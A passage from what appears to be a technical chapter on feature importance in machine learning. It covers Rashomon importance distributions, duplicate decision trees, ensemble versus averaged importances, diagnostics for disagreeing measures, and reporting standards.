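3. Compute the feature's importance for each of these models.
4. For each value k, record the share of models whose importance is at most k.
5. Repeat, and average these shares over the resamples.

The result is a distribution of importance values, from which an analyst can read the average importance or the probability that it exceeds zero. Each resample has the same weight, however many models its Rashomon set contains. The method works with most global importance measures, including permutation and conditional importance. Donnelly and colleagues prove that 738 resamples are enough to estimate any one of these probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the error from using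 a limited number of resamples.

A stronger theorem connects the distribution to the process that generated the data. It assumes that models with nearly the same losses as the true function also have nearly the same importances. Strongly redundant features can violate this assumption. For example, if x2 is a copy of x1, the models x1 and 3x1 − 2x2 have the same losses but different importances.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated classification problems. It and four simpler methods all separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones perfectly. In a harder test, they used one training set to construct an interval for each feature's importance, then computed the feature's importance to the true function on 500 new data sets. The intervals from the Rashomon importance distribution contained 95% of these values, while each competing method missed almost all of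 them for at least one feature. The intervals were also more consistent across independent data sets. On the problems with noise, the median overlap between pairs of intervals was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for methods that used the Rashomon set without resampling.

They then used sparse decision trees to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in 14,614 infected cells from two donors. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier study had connected with HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. Three other highly ranked genes had known links to HIV.

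The 78.4% shows that most good trees used LINC00486. Donnelly and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but its range of importance included zero in 96.2% of the resamples, which suggests that at least some good trees could usually do without it. Resampling cells from two donors also can't show how much the result would vary between people, so the finding is better treated as a candidate for laboratory work.

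### When one function counts many times

The Rashomon importance distribution is defined over functions, but software usually lists trees and counts a function once for every tree that expresses it. The structure of the trees can therefore affect the result, even with permutation importance.

Suppose that in Example A, x2 equals 1 in 90% of the rows instead of half. A tree that tests only x1 is then wrong in 5% of rows. If a Rashomon set contained this tree and the two trees that compute x1 · x2, the importances of x2 would be 0, 0.09 and 0.09 under 0/1 loss. Counting trees gives x2 a two-thirds probability of positive importance and an average of 0.06. Counting functions gives a probability of one half and an average of 0.045. The range is 0 to 0.09 either way, so duplicates don't affect model class reliance.

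McTavish and colleagues used TreeFARMS, a program that finds every tree in a Rashomon set, to measure how common duplicates are in four data sets. They set a maximum depth of three, a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf and a margin of 0.02. The table shows averages over five subsets of each data set.

| Data set | All trees | Trees without useless final splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
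| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Only about one in six of the COMPAS trees computes a distinct function. Many of the duplicates contain a final split that leads to the same label on both sides. Each such split adds one leaf, which raises the penalty by 0.01, so the best tree can gain two of them and stay within the margin. TreeFARMS can remove these trees, but duplicates that test features in a different order remain.

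### Finding the duplicates

To find the remaining duplicates, McTavish and colleagues convert each tree to logical formulas, one for each label. They write every path that leads to the label as a list of conditions and join the lists with "or". They then simplify each formula with the Quine–McCluskey method.

In Example A, one tree tests x1 first and outputs 0 if "x1 = 0, or x1 = 1 and x2 = 0". The other tests x2 first and outputs 0 if "x2 = 0, or x2 = 1 and x1 = 0". Both formulas simplify to "x1 = 0 or x2 = 0", so the program treats the trees as duplicates and keeps only one. Removing duplicates this way is suitable for importances under 0/1 loss, but it could merge trees with different scores because the formulas describe only labels.

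The simplification begins by listing every minimal set of conditions that guarantees a label. This list can grow exponentially with the size of the tree: Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct trees with 6r + 3 nodes that have at least 2^r minimal sets for one label. The software took 0.13 seconds for a tree of 21 nodes, 40 seconds for 33 nodes and 46 minutes for 39 nodes.

The method could also miss duplicates unless the software always returns the same shortest formula for a function. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that no one has formally proved that it does. Missed duplicates could only make the number of distinct functions too high, since trees that compute different functions never have the same formula.

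Their own test, which compares the two trees' paths, avoids both problems. Its running time grows at most with the product of the trees' sizes and the size of the smaller tree. But it compares only two trees at a time, so sorting the 12,785 COMPAS trees into 2,135 groups could take up to 27 million comparisons. The formula method simplifies each tree once and then looks for matches. Its exponential growth is unlikely to matter for these trees, because a tree of depth three has at most seven splits. For larger trees, the pairwise test is the safer choice.

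### How much the correction helps

McTavish and colleagues tested the effect of removing duplicates in a simulation with three binary features. X1 and X2 are independent and each equal 1 with probability √0.5, so their product X1 · X2 equals 1 half of the time. X3 matches this product in 95% of cases, and Y matches X3 in 95% of cases. They took the permutation importance of the model f(x) = x3 as the truth and measured the average distance between it and the Rashomon importance distribution.

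| Feature | Distance with duplicates | Distance without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| X2 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| X3 | 0.232 | 0.182 |

A likely reason for the improvement is that x1 · x2 predicts Y nearly as well as x3 (9.5% error versus 5%), and two different trees can represent it, one testing X1 first and the other X2. Counting both trees gives these variables too much weight.

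The correction removes less than a quarter of the error for each feature. Under 0/1 loss, the true importance of X3 is 0.45, so the remaining distance of 0.182 is large. Removing duplicates can't correct for good models that use X1 and X2 instead of X3.

On real COMPAS data, where the task was to predict whether people would be arrested within two years, the correction made zero importance more likely for age and juvenile crimes, and high importance more likely for the number of prior offences. The changes were statistically significant but small, and no cumulative probability moved by more than about six percentage points. The true importances in these data are unknown.

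### Averaging models or averaging importances

Another way to use many models is to average their predictions and explain the resulting ensemble. Breiman suggested this as an answer to the Rashomon effect, but Fisher and colleagues reply that many different ensembles may also fit the data well. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares variable importance in an ensemble with the average importance across its members. It argues that the ensemble is usually the better choice when the aim is to learn about the population.

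The two approaches can differ even in Example B. Suppose training returns 1.2x1 half the time and 0.8x1 the other half, and the model without X1 is always the ideal 0.6x2. Averaging the two full models gives the correct function, x1.

| Measure for X1 | Model 1.2x1 | Model 0.8x1 | Average of the importances | Importance of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
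| Conditional importance | 1.54 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Permutation importance | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |

For LOCO, each full model's squared error is 0.04 higher than it should be, so each importance is 0.04 too low. Averaging more importances does not correct this. For the other two measures, the errors have opposite signs and cancel.

Paillard and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A model's excess risk is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. The error in a LOCO estimate equals the excess risk of the model without the feature minus that of the full model, plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. Averaging importances can reduce the sampling error but not the excess risks. Averaging the models' predictions reduces the excess risks under squared error, unless the models are all the same.

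If B models have errors with correlation ρ, the excess risk due to variation between models falls to this fraction of its original size:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is 0.55. Averaging more varied models improves the result but does not correct errors that all the models share.

The theorem matters most for flexible models. The LOCO guarantee from Williamson and colleagues requires the error in the predictions to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Paillard and colleagues argue that neural networks and random forests often learn more slowly than this when there are many features, so excess risk can remain the main source of error even in large samples.

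They extend the result to SAGE, where the error combines the excess risks for all subsets of features. For conditional and permutation importance, they show that averaging the models' importances gives nearly the same answer as computing the importance of the averaged model, because each measure uses the same model on both sides of its comparison and that model's excess risk cancels. For permutation importance, this requires the model to be accurate on shuffled rows too, and otherwise the two answers can differ greatly. If X2 is a copy of X1, the models 3x1 − 2x2 and −x1 + 2x2 both predict perfectly apart from noise, and their average is x1. The importance of X1 averages 10 across the two models but is 2 for the averaged model.

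The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Paillard and colleagues simulated three nonlinear outcomes with 20 features and trained neural networks and random forests. For LOCO and SAGE, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate importances than averaging the importances of individual models, and it better separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. Averaging sometimes gave less variable estimates, but they were more biased. For conditional importance, the two approaches differed negligibly.

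They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for its members. The ensemble's importances and the averaged importances both identified well-known markers such as leptin. The ensemble also gave clear LOCO importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins linked to insulin and body fat, whereas the error bars for their averaged importances largely overlapped zero.

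This comparison probably favours the ensemble more than a comparison with a Rashomon set would. The ten models' settings varied widely, and most of the models were clearly worse than the ensemble. A Rashomon set excludes models whose loss is too high. The experiments averaged importances over models trained on resampled data or with different random seeds, not over full Rashomon sets.

An ensemble also gives only one importance per feature, which hides any disagreement between its members. A researcher estimating LOCO or SAGE in the population can accept this because the ensemble reduces the error. An auditor checking how much a secret model could depend on race needs the range of importances across equally accurate models, because the secret model may be at either end of it.

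## Reading measures that disagree

Importance measures often rank the features of one model differently. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The data cover 731 days and 12 features, such as temperature, wind speed and day of the week. On test data, the forest explained 90% of the variance and had a root mean squared error of 623 rentals.

The six features with the highest permutation importance were the number of days since the start of 2011, temperature, year, humidity, season and month. LOCO's top six included four of these (the day count, temperature, humidity and season) in a different order. Ewald and colleagues report permutation importances of up to about 900,000 squared rentals. Shuffling a feature with that importance would raise the forest's typical error from 623 rentals to about 1,135.

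### What each ranking supports

The permutation ranking suggests that this forest relies heavily on the day count. That matters to anyone who wants to use the forest in 2013, because every day count from that year is outside the training range. The ranking doesn't show which features contain information that the others don't. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the top five features tend to share information with others, or may not be associated with rentals at all.

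From LOCO, they conclude that at least six features are associated with rentals given all the others: weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday. This can't be right for season, month and weekday, because the day count determines the date, so these three features add no information once the day count is known. For example, forty days after 1 January 2011 is Thursday 10 February, in winter.

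The theorem behind the conclusion assumes that the models with and without the feature are both the best possible, but a forest is not. It would need separate splits for each of 104 weeks to reconstruct the weekday from the day count. A weekday column makes those splits unnecessary, so a positive LOCO for weekday describes the learner rather than the population. The conclusion is safer for the weather features, which the date doesn't determine, but the analyst still needs a test or an interval.

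Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute this reading of the permutation ranking. They fitted boosted trees, a forest, a neural network and a support vector model to the bicycle data, and year had a permutation importance close to zero in all of them. They take this as evidence against the warning that permutation importance can be high for features associated with rentals only through other features. But year was among the top six features in the first forest. When the day count is available, a model can predict well whether or not it uses year, so a near-zero importance in some models doesn't rule out a high one in another.

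### The same model under four measures

Example B shows how much disagreement to expect between the measures when nothing has gone wrong. The table gives the importance values for the ideal model f(x) = x1 under squared error, and the values X1 would have if the features were independent.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X1 if independent of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional importance | 1.28 | 0 | 2 |
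| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement is a difference in scale. Under squared error, halving the permutation and conditional importances makes them comparable with LOCO and conditional SAGE. The values for X1 are then 1 for permutation importance, 0.64 for conditional importance and LOCO, and 0.82 for conditional SAGE. The remaining differences come from the 0.36 of predictive information that X1 shares with X2. Permutation importance includes all of it, conditional importance and LOCO include none, and conditional SAGE includes half.

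Interactions, by contrast, push SAGE below LOCO. In Example A, each coin has a LOCO of 0.125 but a SAGE value of only 0.094, because LOCO counts the full interaction for both coins while SAGE divides it between them. A SAGE value above LOCO therefore suggests shared information, and one below LOCO suggests an interaction. If a feature has both, the two effects can cancel.

### A diagnostic guide

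Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as publication year or whether the results matched their intuition. The pattern of disagreement between measures is more informative than such grounds. The guide below applies when the analyst used the same data and squared error for every measure, and the same fitted model for every measure that doesn't require retraining.

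| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High permutation importance, low conditional importance | Redundancy or extrapolation | Predict the feature from the others, then shuffle related features as a block |
| Credit from conditional SAGE or SHAP, no permutation importance | The model ignores a feature that is correlated with one it uses | Replace the feature with a constant and see whether any prediction changes |
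| LOCO far from half the conditional importance | A poor fit, or a refit that compensates | Regress the outcome on the predictions, then repeat both fits |

To separate redundancy from extrapolation, the analyst can first measure how well the other features predict the one in question. In Example B, X2 explains 36% of the variance of X1, and conditional importance is 36% lower than permutation importance. The two percentages are equal for linear models with the best coefficients. For other models, the first is a rough guide to the second. In the Boston housing regression, the importance of land zoning falls from about 220 to 0.72. Redundancy alone would explain this fall only if the other features accounted for about 99.7% of the variance in zoning. A fall this large suggests extrapolation, which a plot of the predictions can confirm.

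Shuffling related features as a block shows whether the information they share is useful. The block has high importance if its columns are copies of a useful feature, but almost none if they are near-copies whose effects cancel, as in 0.36x1 − 0.36x2.

*Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* recommends deleting redundant features one at a time and recomputing the importances before deciding about the next. The chapter also suggests leaving out two features at once to find the importance they share, which is 0.36 in Example B.

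In Example B, conditional SAGE gives X2 credit but permutation importance gives it none, because the model does not use X2. Permutation importance can also be zero for a feature that changes the predictions without improving them. Replacing the column with a constant distinguishes these cases. If no prediction changes on the real rows or on shuffled ones, the model does not use the feature. Training a model on the feature alone then shows whether it could be a useful substitute, for example if X1 became too expensive to measure.

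When LOCO is far from half the conditional importance, the full model may rely too much or too little on the feature. Suppose training in Example B returned 1.5x1 instead of x1, while the model without X1 was the ideal 0.6x2. Conditional importance would be 1.92, but LOCO would be only 0.39, well below half of that (0.96), because the refitted model does not have the full model's error. Regressing the outcome on the full model's predictions in the test data would reveal the problem, because the slope would be about 0.67 instead of 1. If the model's coefficient were half the correct value, the slope would be 2.

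A slope of 1 doesn't prove that the fit is good, because a model that misses an interaction can also have one. The analyst should therefore compare the model's test loss with that of a more flexible learner. If the fit is good, the analyst should next check the conditional sampler and the refit. Repeating both fits with several random seeds shows how much LOCO varies by chance, and retuning the reduced model shows whether its settings were unsuitable.

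### A simulation with near-copies

The correct importances are unknown in real data, so researchers compare measures on simulated data. Ewald and colleagues drew 10,000 rows with five features. X1, X3 and X5 were independent standard Gaussians, X2 was almost an exact copy of X1, and X4 was a slightly noisier copy of X3. The outcome was Y = X4 + X5 + X4 · X5 plus a little noise. They trained a linear model with all pairwise interactions and a random forest on 70% of the rows, computed importances on the rest, and repeated the random steps 50 times.

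X3, X4 and X5 each help to predict the outcome on their own. Leave-one-covariate-in and the conditional SAGE value function for a single feature identified exactly these three with both models. Permutation importance identified X4 and X5 but missed X3, probably because the models relied on X4 instead. It also gave importance to the irrelevant X1 and X2 in the linear model, because of that model's term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. Marginal SAGE values were mostly negative for the linear model, and Ewald and colleagues found them inconclusive.

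Conditional importance, LOCO and the gain in the conditional SAGE value function from adding a feature last all singled out X5 as associated with the outcome given all the other features. Ewald and colleagues count this as correct, but strictly X4 should qualify too, since the outcome depends on it directly and X3 doesn't determine it completely. The ideal LOCO is about 0.02 for X4 and 2.01 for X5, so X4 is almost invisible when the largest importance is scaled to 1, as in their charts. Yet losing X4 would triple the squared error of a perfect model, from 0.01 to 0.03. Analysts who report only relative importances can miss effects like this.

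Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the importance of X1 and X2 in the linear model is an estimation error caused by near-perfect correlation. They are right about the cause. With 7,000 training rows and so little difference between the two columns, each coefficient has a standard error of about 1.2, so a coefficient of 0.36 is ordinary noise. But reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 100 million rows, so the false importance of near-copies remains a problem at realistic sample sizes, even though it would disappear with unlimited data.

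### Tests across several model types

Reyero Lobo and colleagues used milder correlations in their own simulation. They drew ten Gaussian features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and less between features further apart. The outcome combined two linear effects, a squared term, and a product of two features. They trained boosted trees on 5,000 rows with at least 50 random seeds, then repeated the experiment with a forest, a neural network, and a support vector model.

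LOCO, conditional importance and the last-feature gain in the conditional SAGE value function all measure unique information. Once the researchers put them on a common scale, they agreed closely on the relevant features. They also gave almost no importance to irrelevant features, as did permutation importance and marginal SAGE. As expected, conditional SAGE and leave-one-covariate-in gave importance to irrelevant features that were correlated with relevant ones. With the forest, leave-one-covariate-in also gave some relevant features negative importance, so it did poorly even at measuring how well a feature predicts on its own.

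They also tested permutation importance on more than ten kinds of model in eight simulated settings, most with correlations of up to 0.9. Irrelevant features had negligible importance in nearly all cases. In some settings with high correlation, their importance was small but positive for neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, though far below that of relevant features. Together with the near-copy results, these findings suggest that a well-fitted model usually limits false permutation importance at moderate correlations, but not when two columns are almost identical.

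LOCO was the least stable of the measures with the same target. The bicycle data included an artificial irrelevant feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real ones. Its LOCO importance was often nonzero because the refitted models varied. Estimating the two losses on separate halves of the data, as Williamson and colleagues do, increased the variation. Conditional importance varied less, so it is the better choice for screening out irrelevant features if the analyst has a good sampler.

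### Importance from tabular foundation models

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to predict on new tables, also recover importance well. These models take labelled rows as context and predict without updating their weights, so LOCO only requires deleting a column from the table. They compared two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and an elastic net.

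The 48 simulated scenarios had 200 or 1,000 training rows, 10 or 50 Gaussian features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within pairs of features, and four types of outcome. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each scenario 50 times and measured importance on separate data. They matched each target to a suitable measure: single-feature models for marginal importance, LOCO for conditional importance and conditional SAGE for Shapley importance. The table shows the average rank correlation between the estimated and true importances, leaving out features unrelated to everything else.

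| Target | Outcome | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Linear | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Nonlinear | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Conditional | Linear | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Conditional | Nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | Interactions only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 to 0.71 | −0.08 |
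| Shapley | Linear | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Shapley | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 to 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Shapley | Interactions only | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.70 | −0.01 |

With flexible models, each measure recovered much of its target's ranking. The foundation models had a clear advantage for marginal importance, a smaller one for conditional importance and little or none for Shapley importance. The Shapley results are also less precise because they cover only the scenarios with ten features, and only four of those ten counted towards the ranking.

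No measure worked with the elastic net when the outcome was nonlinear or consisted only of interactions, because a linear model can't represent those effects. Marginal importance can't identify the relevant features with any model when the outcome consists only of interactions, because its true value is then zero for every feature. Boosted trees still gave estimates far from zero for interaction-only outcomes. The absolute values of these estimates added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.07 times for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2.

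The experiment's design may explain part of this difference. To save computation, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once on all the features and reused the settings, including the number of trees, for every smaller feature set. A model with hundreds of trees and a single feature can easily overfit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that tuning the model separately for each set could change the comparison.

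LOCO performed worst on interactions among many correlated features. With 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, the researchers selected the features with the highest LOCO values, taking as many as were truly relevant. The share of selected features that were relevant was about 67% with TabPFN-3, 57% with TabICLv2 and an average of 75% with the boosted trees.

Accurate predictions did not guarantee accurate importances. When the outcome consisted only of interactions, the foundation models' avoidable error was 22% and 27% of the outcome's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for boosted trees, but LOCO identified the relevant features about equally well for both groups. When each effect applied only above a threshold, the elastic net had an avoidable error of 24%, compared with 6.5% for the foundation models, yet 97% of the features it selected were relevant.

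Analysts may do less well than these results suggest. The SAGE estimates used the true conditional distributions, which an analyst would have to estimate, and all the features were Gaussian. The study also didn't test permutation importance, conditional importance by redrawing, SHAP or LIME.

### What a report of importances should state

Readers can interpret a disagreement between two importances only if they know how the analyst computed each one. A report should state:

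- **Target:** whether the numbers describe one fitted model, a learner or the population.
- **Model:** the learner, its settings, its test performance, and whether the analyst retuned it after removing features.
- **Data:** the number of rows, whether they are training or test rows, the full list of features, and any feature that others determine, as the day count determines the year.
- **Loss or output:** the loss and its units, and whether the importance is a difference or a ratio. For SHAP and LIME, the report should say whether the values explain a score or a label.
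- **Removal method:** shuffling, redrawing, retraining or averaging. Redrawing requires the name of the sampler, Shapley values require the value function and background data, and LIME requires the kernel width and any bins.
- **Repeats:** the number of shuffles, refits or sampled feature orders, and the random seeds.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval or test for each feature, and the source of variation that it covers.

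The right confidence interval depends on whether the importance describes one fitted model or the learner that produced it. Burk and colleagues explain that for one fitted model, a test can compare the losses row by row on a single test set. For a learner, the analyst has to train models on many resamples of the data. Because the resamples overlap, the importance estimates from them are not independent, and an ordinary t-test gives intervals that are too narrow. With K resamples, the corrected test replaces the factor 1/K in the variance of the average with 1/K plus the ratio of test rows to training rows. With 25 resamples and 90% of the rows used for training, this makes the interval about 1.9 times as wide.

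Molnar and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 resamples for permutation importance with this correction, while a later study recommends 25. Burk and colleagues' software shows a warning when users choose fewer than 10. It also offers the correction for LOCO, but they note that no one has specifically studied how well it works for that measure.

A report on tests of several features should also name the correction used for multiple testing. For confirmatory studies, Burk and colleagues recommend limiting the chance of even one false positive, for example with the Bonferroni–Holm method. For exploratory work, they say it is often enough to control the expected share of false positives among the features declared important. With a 5% limit, a list of 20 such features would contain, on average, at most about one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a common way to control this share, and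 the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli method remains valid however the tests depend on one another.
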